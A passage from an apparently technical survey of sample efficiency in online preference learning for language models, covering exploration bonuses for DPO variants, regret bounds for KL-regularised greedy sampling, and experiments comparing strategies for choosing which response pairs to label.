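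The calculation is correct, but it depends on the choice of zero point for the reward. DPO's formula fixes a zero point that always makes Z(x) equal to 1. VPO instead sets the average reward under π_cal to zero, so its bonus does vary with the policy. GEB accepts that the terms VPO, XPO and SELM use in training satisfy its framework, so the criticism applies more to the general formula than to the algorithms. The criticism is stronger if a developer replaces the KL penalty with another measure of distance, such as the Hellinger distance, because the general formula then pushes the policy towards responses that the reference policy already produces often.

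GEB calls a bonus optimistic if it raises a response's probability more when the reference policy generates that response less often. Many formulas meet this condition. With the usual KL penalty, the learner can maximise the average of −π(y | x), 1/π(y | x) or arctanh(1 − π(y | x)) over responses from the reference policy. XPO and SELM use −log π(y | x) instead. All of these bonuses lower the probability of responses that the reference policy often generates. To avoid suppressing good responses, GEB's implementation applies the bonus only to the losing response in each comparison.

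A response can be rare without being uncertain, because people may have compared it many times during training, or it may differ only in wording from responses they have compared. In DEPO, Zhang and colleagues instead measure uncertainty from past comparisons. They average the reference model's last-layer activations over each response and compress the result to 512 features. If z is the difference between the features of two responses, the pair's uncertainty is proportional to √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V is the sum of z zᵀ over all past comparisons plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.

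In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs that differ only in length, suppose every difference is one unit and the multiple is 1. The square root is then 0.03 for another pair that differs only in length and 1 for a pair that differs only in tone. DEPO adds the uncertainty to the predicted reward gap before converting the result into a win rate, so the unfamiliar difference in tone gets a much larger bonus.

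The implementation only partly follows this idea. To save computing time, it evaluates the bonus on stored pairs instead of on new responses from the policy being trained. Each pair's uncertainty is therefore a fixed number inside the logistic function and affects training only by changing the function's slope. More uncertainty flattens the slope and weakens the bonus for that pair, unless the policy has already made the sampler's response much less likely.

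The theoretical guarantees are also weaker than they seem. DEPO's bound on the shortfall in win rate keeps a factor that is exponential in the reward scale. Zhang and colleagues' bound of order √(dT/v) is never smaller than d√T, though they present it as an improvement on d√T when the comparisons vary enough. Here v is a lower bound on the average squared size of z in every direction of the feature space. Because they assume that z has length at most 1, its average squared sizes in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so v cannot exceed 1/d.

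### Measured gains

Most comparisons of these methods use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model judges answers against a baseline's answers. The table gives win rates after three rounds of training, corrected for answer length. The methods in each row were trained for the same number of rounds, so the figures show better results from similar amounts of feedback. They don't measure how many labels a developer could save.

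| Experiment and starting model | DPO, no bonus | Earlier bonus | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 22.2% | – | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | – | 34.7% |
| SE-POPO, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1% | 38.2% (XPO) | 40.1% |
| GEB, three versions, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 25.7% | – | 24.9% to 28.3% |
| DEPO, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1% | 40.1% (POPO) | 41.6% |

The gains are smaller when the reward model that labelled the training pairs also scores the results. Chen and colleagues consider this the more realistic test, because in practice the same people would label the pairs and judge the results. On new prompts like those in training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, XPO 73.0% and DPO 72.4%. In the DEPO experiments, the win rates were 74.1% for DEPO, 73.2% for POPO and 72.5% for DPO, with a reported variation of about half a point either way.

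GEB's experiments suggest that the older bonuses don't help reliably. With Llama-3-8B-SFT, XPO (72.4%) and VPO (71.6%) did worse than DPO (73.1%), while the three GEB versions scored 74.3% to 75.0%. With a Mistral model, SELM (77.6%) did worse than DPO (78.4%), while GEB scored 79.7% to 81.0%. GEB's policies produced more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy, but the variety of their wording hardly changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 26.9% to 27.4%, compared with 27.0% for DPO.

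DEPO's clearest gains came on programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and 18.8% of the medium ones on the first attempt. The other three methods solved between 57.6% and 58.4% of the easy problems and between 14.5% and 15.2% of the medium ones. On hard problems, DEPO led XPO by only 0.3 points.

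The choice of the second response in a pair can matter as much as the bonus. Chen and colleagues trained DPO without a bonus in two ways, drawing both responses from the latest policy or drawing one from the reference policy. The win rates were 87.0% and 86.8%, respectively, after two rounds, and 91.2% and 89.4% after three. The 1.8-point gap after three rounds is larger than the 1.1 points between DPO and SE-POPO on similar prompts. In DEPO's experiments, drawing both responses from the latest policy was also better, by 0.8 points.

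This fits Li and Yan's second example, in which a weak partner loses so often that its comparisons provide little information. But the better option here was to draw both responses from the latest policy, as VPO does in their first example. VPO fails in that example only if the policy has almost stopped producing the best response, and a language model trained for only three rounds may still write varied enough answers to avoid this.

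## When is greedy sampling enough?

Greedy sampling draws responses from the KL-regularised policy for the current reward estimate and adds no bonus for uncertainty. Online DPO without a bonus works this way, and in the experiments above it often came within a few points of the methods that explore deliberately. In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so one unlucky label can make it abandon the best response for good. The KL penalty prevents this because a regularised policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce. The strength of the penalty determines how much probability the policy keeps on these responses, and so how many labels greedy sampling needs.

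### How far apart two regularised policies can be

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy for a reward function r is π_ref × exp(eta × r) / Z. The exponential lies between 1 and exp(eta), and so does Z, which is the average of that exponential over the reference policy's responses. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−eta) ≤ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(eta).

Wu and colleagues build their analysis on this inequality, which they say earlier work had largely overlooked. Applying it to two reward functions r and s gives

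π_r(y | x) / π_s(y | x) ≤ exp(2 × eta).

If the reference policy gives a response a probability of 1%, then at eta = 1 every regularised policy gives it between 0.37% and 2.7%. At eta = 5, they give it between 0.007% and 60%. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, so the ratio of the probabilities that two such policies give the same response can be infinite.

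If rewards span a range of R_max instead of 1, the same argument holds with eta × R_max in place of eta. A weak penalty with small rewards therefore has the same effect on the policy as a strong penalty with large rewards.

### From 1/epsilon² to 1/epsilon

The KL penalty also reduces the effect of small errors in the reward. As derived earlier, using another policy instead of the optimal policy π* lowers the objective by beta times the KL divergence between them. For small errors in the reward, that divergence grows with the square of the error.

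For example, two equally good responses might have equal probability under the reference policy, with eta = 1. A learner that estimates one to be better by 0.1 produces it 52.5% of the time and loses 0.00125 in J. An error of 0.01 reduces J by a hundredth as much. Without the penalty, a learner with errors of size 0.1 may choose a response that is worse by 0.1 and lose the full 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues turned this into a general bound in 2024. The shortfall is at most eta times the squared error of the estimated reward, averaged over responses from the policy for some blend of the true and estimated rewards. With n labels, the squared error shrinks like 1/n, so the shortfall can too, and reaching a shortfall of epsilon takes on the order of 1/epsilon labels. Earlier analyses of the same objective bounded the shortfall by the average size of the error, which shrinks only like 1/√n. They therefore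 required on the order of 1/epsilon² labels, the same rate as without the penalty.

The improvement has a limit. For eta above 4 and epsilon below 1/256, Zhao and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs, on some problem, at least on the order of

min(eta / epsilon, 1 / epsilon²) × log N

labels. The first term is the smaller one only when epsilon is below 1/eta. With eta = 50 and epsilon = 0.002, the terms are 25,000 and 250,000, so the penalty could reduce the count by a factor of ten. With eta = 500 they are equal, and the penalty saves nothing.

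The algorithm that reaches the faster rate has no bonus and collects only two batches. People first label responses from the reference policy. The learner fits a reward model, computes the regularised policy for that model, and has people label responses from that policy. It then refits the reward model to both batches. Up to a shared factor of exp(R_max) × log(N/delta), the first batch needs about eta² × D² labels and the second about eta/epsilon. The coverage measure D² is the largest ratio of a reward function's squared error on any response to its average squared error under the reference policy, after allowing a shift for each prompt.

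The first batch brings the error below about 1/eta on every response. The first fitted policy and the final one then differ by at most a constant factor, so the second batch covers the responses the final policy is likely to produce. Poor coverage by the reference policy therefore adds to the label count instead of multiplying it. The first batch can still be much larger than the second. With D² = 100, eta = 50 and epsilon = 0.002, the first takes 250,000 labels and the second takes 25,000. A reference policy chosen to cover d features as evenly as possible has a D² of order d, but nobody chooses language models for that purpose, so their D² may be far higher.

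### Greedy sampling with logarithmic regret

Later work extended the fast rate to regret, at first with numerical rewards and an optimistic bonus. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that the bonus is unnecessary with preference labels. Their greedy learner runs the usual loop, sampling one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.

The proof combines the two facts above. The shortfall in a round is at most eta times the squared error under a blended policy. The blended policy is at most exp(2 × eta) times as likely as the current policy to produce any given response, so the shortfall is at most eta × exp(2 × eta) times the squared error on the comparison that the learner is about to request. The eluder dimension, which limits how often new pairs can surprise the learner, bounds the sum of those errors. Regret is therefore of order

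eta × exp(2 × eta) × eluder dimension × log(NT/delta),

which grows only logarithmically with T. Wu and colleagues state a smaller factor, exp(eta), in their theorem, but *When Greedy Sampling Explores* traces their proof and finds eta × exp(2 × eta).

Greedy use of the estimate also works on a fixed dataset. If the pairs come from the reference policy, Wu and colleagues prove that

6 × eta × exp(2 × eta + 1) × log(N/delta) / epsilon

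labels are enough. With a million candidate functions, delta = 0.05 and epsilon = 0.01, this is about 200,000 labels at eta = 1, or a million after the correction to their error bound described earlier. At eta = 5 it is 3 billion before the correction.

In simulations with six possible responses and eta = 1, greedy sampling and optimistic methods accumulated regret at similar rates. Greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret, which is consistent with its larger constant.

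### Removing the eluder dimension

For rich reward classes the eluder dimension can be enormous, as the example of the single ReLU neuron showed. *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, published in September 2026, replaces it with log T. The algorithm is the one from Wu and colleagues, and only the proof is new. For comparisons it runs roughly as follows:

1. **Bound the shortfall by an error.** The shortfall in round t is at most eta × S_t. Here S_t is the mean squared error in the estimated reward gap between a response from the blended policy and one from the reference policy.
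2. **Bound that error using every earlier round.** The current fit has a small total error under all the past policies together, of order log(NT/delta). The blended policy is at most exp(2 × eta) times as likely as any one of them to produce a given response. S_t is therefore at most exp(2 × eta) times the error under each past policy, and so at most exp(2 × eta) times their average. With t − 1 past policies, this makes S_t at most of order exp(2 × eta) × log(NT/delta) / (t − 1).
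3. **Add up the rounds.** The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to 1/(T − 1) is at most 1 + log T.

The regret is therefore of order

eta × exp(2 × eta) × log T × log(NT/delta).

Wu and colleagues analyzed how wrong a learner's prediction for the next pair could be after it had seen the earlier pairs. The newer proof doesn't need this analysis, because every past policy gave each response at least exp(−2 × eta) times the probability that the next policy will give it.

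This is consistent with the earlier example of a million responses, where one has a reward of 1, the rest have 1/2, and finding the good one takes on the order of a million tries. With a strong penalty, the learner does well partly because the optimal policy is close to the reference policy, where the learner starts. Suppose the reference policy is uniform. At eta = 1, the optimal policy writes the good response only 1.6 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses about 0.00000015 per round. At eta = 50, the optimal policy writes the good response more than 99.99% of the time. The learner then loses 0.22 per round until it finds that response, which still takes about a million tries.

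### How strong the penalty has to be

The table evaluates the new bound for 100,000 rounds, a million candidate functions and delta = 0.05, ignoring constants. The last column compares it with the bound for a learner that adds an error bar to each estimated reward. That learner's bound is of order eta × eluder dimension × log(NT/delta), so greedy sampling has the better bound only if the eluder dimension is larger than the figure in the last column.

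| eta | eta × exp(2 × eta) | Greedy bound, regret per round | Eluder dimension needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.004 | 31 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.024 | 85 |
| 2 | 109 | 0.36 | 630 |
| 3 | 1,210 | 3.9 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 110,000 | 360 | 250,000 |

By eta = 3, the bound is useless at this number of rounds because it exceeds 1 per round, and rewards only range from 0 to 1. At eta = 5, the bound takes about 70 million rounds to fall below 1 per round. The constants weaken the bound further. The paper states them in the version for numerical rewards, where the bound at eta = 1 stays above 1 per round for the first 420,000 rounds.

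Penalties in real training are much weaker than any in the table. The beta values that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT correspond to an eta between 50 and 100, and exp(2 × 50) is about 3 × 10⁴³. A small reward range would help, because only the product eta × R_max matters. But for eta = 50 to act like eta = 1, the rewards of any two responses to a prompt could differ by at most 0.02. People would then prefer the better response at most 50.5% of the time, which is too close to chance for the labels to be useful in training.

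Measurements also suggest that the factor exp(2 × eta × R_max) can be large in practice. In the RLHF run that Ye and colleagues cited, the trained policy's average ratio to the initial policy exceeded e^25. If the trained policy had the form π_r, with the initial policy as its reference, that ratio could not exceed exp(eta × R_max). In that case, eta × R_max was at least 25 and the factor was at least 5 × 10²¹.

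A better proof could reduce the exponent but probably not remove it. In the example by Xie and colleagues from the previous section, online DPO can stay well below the optimum for a number of rounds that grows like exp(eta/8). At eta = 1 that number is less than one, so the example is a problem only when the penalty is weak.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* draws the same conclusion from its own bounds. Ignoring logarithms, it bounds the regret of the learner with error bars at order min(eta × d, √(dT)), where d is the eluder dimension and T is the number of rounds. With d = 100 and T = 100,000, the first term is 500 at eta = 5, and the comparable figure for greedy sampling is 1.3 million. Once eta passes about 32, the second term is smaller, so the bound becomes the one for an ordinary bandit problem and the learner with error bars loses the fast rate too.

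In the paper's simulation, too, which learner does better depends on eta. Both learners ran for 5,000 rounds at each of ten values of eta from 0.5 to 2,000, with numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values. At large values it could settle on inferior responses, and the learner with error bars had lower regret. A problem this small can't show where the switch would happen for a language model. The modest gains from bonuses in language-model experiments suggest that greedy sampling often does far better than its worst-case bound, at least over a few rounds of training.

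### Asking only for the best response

All these results count a policy as imperfect until it gives every response the right probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, asks only whether the fitted reward model ranks the best response first. This matters to a developer who uses the reward model to pick one answer from several. If ŷ is the response with the highest fitted reward and y* the one with the highest true reward, the *temperature-zero regret* is the average over prompts of

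r(x, y*) − r(x, ŷ).

The name comes from the temperature setting that controls randomness in language models, since a model at temperature zero always gives its top-ranked output.

Suppose two responses have equal reference probability, the true reward gap is 1, the fitted gap is 0.5, and eta = 1. The regularised policy produces the better response 62% of the time instead of the optimal 73%. This lowers J by 0.028, even though the temperature-zero regret is already zero.

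Kang proves two regret bounds, assuming that the true reward function belongs to a compact class. In greedy online training, where both responses come from the current policy, the expected total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long training lasts. When the responses come from the reference policy, on the order of log(1/epsilon) comparisons are enough to reduce the expected regret to epsilon.

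Both results need a margin, meaning that under every reward function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed amount. Picking a wrong response then loses at least that much reward. Together with compactness, the margin also means that any function whose mistakes lose reward predicts labels worse than the true function by at least some amount g in average log loss. Each new comparison adds evidence against such functions, so the chance that one of them still fits best shrinks exponentially with n, and the sum of these chances over all n is finite.

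The label count grows only logarithmically as epsilon shrinks, but much faster as g shrinks. When g is 0.1, roughly the extra loss from predicting 50% on every pair when the true probability is 73%, the offline theorem requires about 1.8 million comparisons to reach epsilon = 0.01. This assumes centred rewards between −1 and 1, a largest possible loss of 1, and a class that a million functions cover closely enough. Reaching epsilon = 0.001 takes only 12% more comparisons, but at g = 0.01 both counts are at least a hundred times as large.

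The online bound on total regret also contains an exponential factor, because the proof has to allow for people comparing responses from policies that may have moved away from the reference policy. For pairs, the factor is exp(8 × eta × B), where B is the largest centred reward in absolute value. With B = 0.5, this is 55 at eta = 1 and 485 million at eta = 5. The theorem also doesn't cover what users experience during training, since the people who label responses still read those the policy samples at random.

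### How demanding is the margin?

Kang defends the margin by arguing that people can't reliably tell apart responses with nearly equal rewards, so only meaningful differences should count. That is a reason not to care which of two near-equal responses wins, but the near-ties still exist. A language model can produce almost any string of text, including an answer and the same answer with one comma moved, and the theorem requires a clear winner among all possible responses.

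Requiring the margin in every candidate function is even more restrictive. Suppose one setting of a reward model's weights ranks A first and another ranks B first. If the developer can gradually change the first setting into the second without leaving the class, two responses must tie for first place somewhere along the way, which violates the margin. A linear or neural reward model whose weights can vary continuously over a connected range therefore satisfies the condition only if all its settings agree on the best response. In that case, the developer needs no labels. The theorem is nontrivial for finite classes and for classes that split into separate pieces.

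Exponential rates don't always require assumptions about the margins of every alternative. Chen and Tan's offline result, described earlier, depends on the margins of the actual problem, although it assumes linear rewards.

Kang's simulation suggests that a margin is rare even in a small problem. It uses six responses and rewards that depend on five prompt features and five response features. The script generated random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which took 47 attempts. In that problem, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100 at eta = 1, 2 and 3. With offline data, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 versus 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). As Kang acknowledges, the fitted class violates the margin condition because it contains a reward function that scores all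 responses equally. Fast identification of the best response therefore seems possible under weaker conditions than the theorem's, at least when the true rewards are well separated.

### What the base model makes tractable

A learner also has to draw the responses that it asks about. In their 2025 work on the base model, Foster and colleagues study how many draws that takes. The base model is the reference policy, and its coverage of the optimal policy is

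C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses.

C is roughly the number of responses a learner must draw from the base model to get a good one. By the same argument as before, it is at most exp(R_max/beta), so a strong penalty guarantees good coverage. With a weak penalty, coverage depends on how likely the base model already is to produce good responses.

The number of labels and the number of sampled responses that online DPO needs both grow with coverage, C. On some problems it needs at least on the order of min(C, exp(R_max/beta)) labels, because it learns about a good response only after happening to generate it. Exploration bonuses can remove C from the label count, but Foster and colleagues prove that no method can remove it from the number of responses drawn in the setting they study. There, policies reweight the base model according to d features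 of each response, and the learner can reach responses only by sampling and sees their features only after drawing them. With R_max = 1 and enough features, any such learner must draw at least on the order of min(C, exp(1/(2 × beta))) responses, unless it queries at least an eighth of all possible responses.

In the proof, the learner must find one good response that the base model rarely writes. It can draw from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C draws. It can also guess feature weights that would make the response likely, but in a high-dimensional space almost every guess is wrong. At beta = 0.02, exp(1/(2 × beta)) is about 72 billion. If the base model's coverage is so poor that C is also this large, the learner needs about that many draws, however few labels it uses.

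Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses few labels and keeps the number of draws polynomial in C. It works in two phases:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model, and request feedback only when a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier pairs cover poorly. The number of requests stays small however many pairs the learner draws.
2. Fit the reward model, then generate each new response by drawing from the base model repeatedly and accepting a draw with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Where the first phase left the reward uncertain, treat the estimated gap as zero. Request feedback on the accepted response and one ordinary draw from the base model, refit, and repeat.

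For numerical rewards and epsilon no larger than beta, the algorithm requests feedback on the order of R_max² × d² / (beta × epsilon) times, which is again a fast rate. Preference labels add a factor exponential in R_max. The number of draws is on the order of C × R_max² / beta², multiplied by the square of the number of feedback requests. With ten features, R_max = 1, beta = epsilon = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the algorithm needs about 10,000 numerical rewards and 10 trillion draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. After training, each answer from the final policy still takes up to about C draws from the base model.

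Exploring token by token instead of drawing whole responses can reduce the number of draws. If the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens at most twice as likely as the base model does, C for the full response can reach 2^100, or about 10³⁰. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computing time depends on the ratio for a single token, which is 2 here. It requires the optimal policy to have a simple form at every token, and linear rewards for whole responses don't guarantee that. Its running time is polynomial but grows much faster with the other quantities than SpannerSampling's does, and Foster and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

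## How many labels do experiments on language models use?

The bounds so far range from a few thousand labels to more than anyone could collect. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) proves that an algorithm that asks for one label per round needs at most on the order of d² / (slope² × epsilon²) labels to come within epsilon of the best policy. With d = 4,096 features, an R_max of 1 and epsilon = 0.1, that is about 43 billion labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Experiments on language models get large improvements with 5,000 to 200,000 labels, though in nearly all of them another model answers the queries in place of people.

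### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving. They started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and used about 200,000 prompts. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices supplied the labels, and the measure of success was the win rate against the starting model. They compared four methods:

- Offline: the learner collects all the labels before training.
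- Periodic: the learner retrains the reward model and the policy after every 400 batches of 64 labels.
- Online: the learner updates both models after every batch of 64.
- Information-directed: the learner updates after every batch and also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pair to ask about.

The last method measures that uncertainty by adding 100 pairs of small neural networks to the reward model. In each pair, one network keeps its random starting weights and the other learns from the labels, and their outputs adjust the main reward estimate. This gives 100 reward estimates, which converge where the labels are informative and remain different elsewhere. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

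The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. The learner computes 100 estimates of the preference probability for each pair and requests a label for the pair whose estimates vary most. If half of the estimates are 90% and half are 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they are all 50%, the variance is zero, and the learner has no reason to request a label that would be random. The variance is also tiny, about 0.00001, if half of the estimates come from a reward gap of 5 and half from a gap of 8, because both gaps give probabilities above 99%. The rule therefore also avoids pairs where the preferred response is already clear. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

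According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 version of RLHF already collected labels for the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues found that choosing queries by uncertainty reached high performance with far fewer labels.

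With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched offline training on 200,000. This saving combines the effects of collecting labels online and choosing which pairs to label. The win-rate curves show that periodic and online collection both improved on offline training, but neither caught up with the information-directed method. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also notes this. Online collection and the choice of pairs therefore both seem to contribute, but two details make it hard to say how much.

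The information-directed method also has a larger reward model. The other methods compute the reward from the language model's internal features with a single linear layer, while this one uses a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Some of its lead over plain online collection may come from that network instead of from better pairs. The periodic learner first retrains after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it has the same kind of data as the offline learner. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a learner that retrains every 1,000 labels.

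Asghari and colleagues report that performance in online RLHF commonly rises and then collapses. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each reward signal that updates the policy.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with one million labels would match offline training with one billion, a gain of 1,000 times. Nobody has measured this. It comes from fitting the formula

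win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's curve, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the offline comparison.

The projection depends heavily on the ratio of the two values of b. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230-fold. If the two values were equal, the gain would stay tenfold.

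Most of the bounds in earlier sections give little reason to expect the gain to grow this way, because they contain the same power of n for offline and online learning, with different constants, which corresponds to equal values of b. The gain could still grow if the starting model almost never produces the best responses, because offline training would then level off. The formula also assumes that the win rate can approach 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if no response has a reward more than 3 above the starting model's, the win rate cannot exceed 95%.

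### How often the policy needs refreshing

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how delaying updates affects DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which matters to a developer who can't update after every batch. One copy of the model wrote responses while another learned from them, and every s training steps the researchers replaced the first copy with the second. For general instructions, a fixed reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers.

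| How often the writing copy changed | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | – | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7% | – |
| Every step (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

The standard errors are between 1.0 and 1.6 points, so the results for intervals of 1 to 100 steps are hard to distinguish, but all of them are clearly better than offline training. A policy that is a few dozen steps out of date apparently still generates useful pairs.

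In these experiments, only the policy goes out of date. The reward model and the answer checker never change, whereas in the loop this report describes, a delay also leaves the policy training on an old reward model. Together with the results of Asghari and colleagues, the experiments suggest that online collection can provide much of its benefit without updating after every batch, but they don't establish how many batches can safely pass between reward model updates.

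### When random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) reports a less encouraging result about choosing pairs. The experiments used online DPO, which has no separate reward model, to train four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. The settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, since training took 625 steps of 64 pairs and used each pair four times. The labels came from three reward models of different quality or from models in the GPT-5 family.

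The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are most random, as measured by their average negative log-probability. It then picks the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The alternative was to pick pairs at random.

Averaged over three runs, random pairs gave the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Their win rate was higher in all six combinations in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The table shows six of the 27 combinations, along with the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the model kept its general abilities.

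| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
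| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Selection helped most with Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where training on random pairs sometimes destroyed the model's general abilities. With the Beaver reward model, the loss averaged 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one run in three losing nearly 30 points and the other two losing almost nothing. Training on selected pairs avoided these collapses, and Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may help reduce variance in fragile settings.

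In the last row of the table, the selected pairs led to a collapse and the random ones did not, which counts against that explanation. With the Skywork reward model on the same task, both methods lost more than 9 points on average with Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B. Selection protected some models on one task, which is too little evidence to recommend it as a safeguard.

Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy from 9 seconds to 181, or about 20 times as long. This matters when another model supplies the labels almost for free, but the extra 172 seconds would be easier to justify with human raters. If a person needs a minute per comparison, a batch of 64 takes more than an hour, and selection would make up for the extra time if it saved three of those labels, though it saved none in these experiments.

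### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because their baselines differ. The tenfold gain is for information-directed collection over offline training, whereas both of the methods Oh and colleagues compared used online data. Their result should be compared with the gap between the online and information-directed curves, which is only part of the tenfold gain.

The selection rules also differ. Asghari and colleagues ask about pairs on which their reward estimates disagree, while the second stage in *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses pairs on which a single estimate is most confident. If that estimate is right, the label is nearly certain in advance and carries little information, so the rule helps only when the confident estimate is often wrong.

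An older experiment that changed only the rule supports this explanation. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model as the rater. The rule that Oh and colleagues later adapted saved many labels at 1 billion parameters but performed almost the same as plain online DPO at 6.9 billion. A rule based on an ensemble of reward models beat online DPO at all three sizes and reached the same win rates with a fifth to a half of the labels.

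That second rule picks the response that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble scores highest, then pairs it with the response for which the ensemble disagrees most about which of the two is better. In a comparison of rules, this produced better final policies than maximising uncertainty alone. Choosing two apparently good responses led to a worse final policy but gave raters the best responses to read during training. A developer who pays annotators would therefore use a different rule from one whose raters are also users.

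Melikidze and colleagues tested selection rules more broadly. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models and used each rule to choose one pair, which a language model then labelled. They used the resulting datasets to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in percentage points, on four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

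| How the rule chose pairs | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Largest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that both look good (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that looks good and one that looks bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap under optimistic estimates (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large and small Qwen models, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

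Pairs chosen for uncertainty alone were worse than random pairs for DPO and about as good for the reward model, where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise. This suggests that the value of uncertain pairs depends on whether the learner has a separate reward model. A label on an uncertain pair can correct a reward model even if both responses are mediocre, and the reward model can then score thousands of new responses. DPO learns directly from the two responses in the pair, so it gains more when one is clearly better.

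Liu and colleagues also found that a separate reward model helped when the policy learned through DPO. At 1 billion parameters, using an ensemble to choose the pairs improved on plain online DPO. Letting the ensemble label some extra pairs, without using more queries, improved the results further. When they kept the policy fixed and only used the learned ensemble to choose the best of several responses, the results stopped improving once the ensemble had converged.

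The good results for large gaps seem to conflict with those of Oh and colleagues, whose rule also favours large gaps. But responses from 30 models of very different ability contain many real differences in quality, and an ensemble trained on the labels predicted where those differences were. Responses from a single policy are more alike, and DPO's implicit reward may be a poor guide to their quality. Nobody has tested the two rules on the same pool of responses.

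Model size explains less of the difference between these results. The largest model in *Random Is Hard to Beat* has 7 billion parameters, and the Gemma model has 9 billion. The ensemble rule of Liu and colleagues kept its advantage in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues leave open what happens above 70 billion.

### The number of labels depends on their use

Melikidze and colleagues also report different savings for DPO and reward model training. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, a saving of at least five sixths of the labels. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the complete original dataset, a saving of about a third.

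The method in the last row of the table assumes that the response from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than the one from a model with 0.6 billion, so it uses no labels. It had the highest average gain with DPO, but its reward model was far worse than one trained on random pairs, and its policies did much worse with two other training methods. Developers who want a reward model for later use therefore can't judge the data by how well a DPO policy trained on them performs.

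*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* likewise evaluated its selection rule by the reward model's accuracy and by how well that model picks the best of several responses. It found consistent improvements over existing rules on both measures.

### Labels from people

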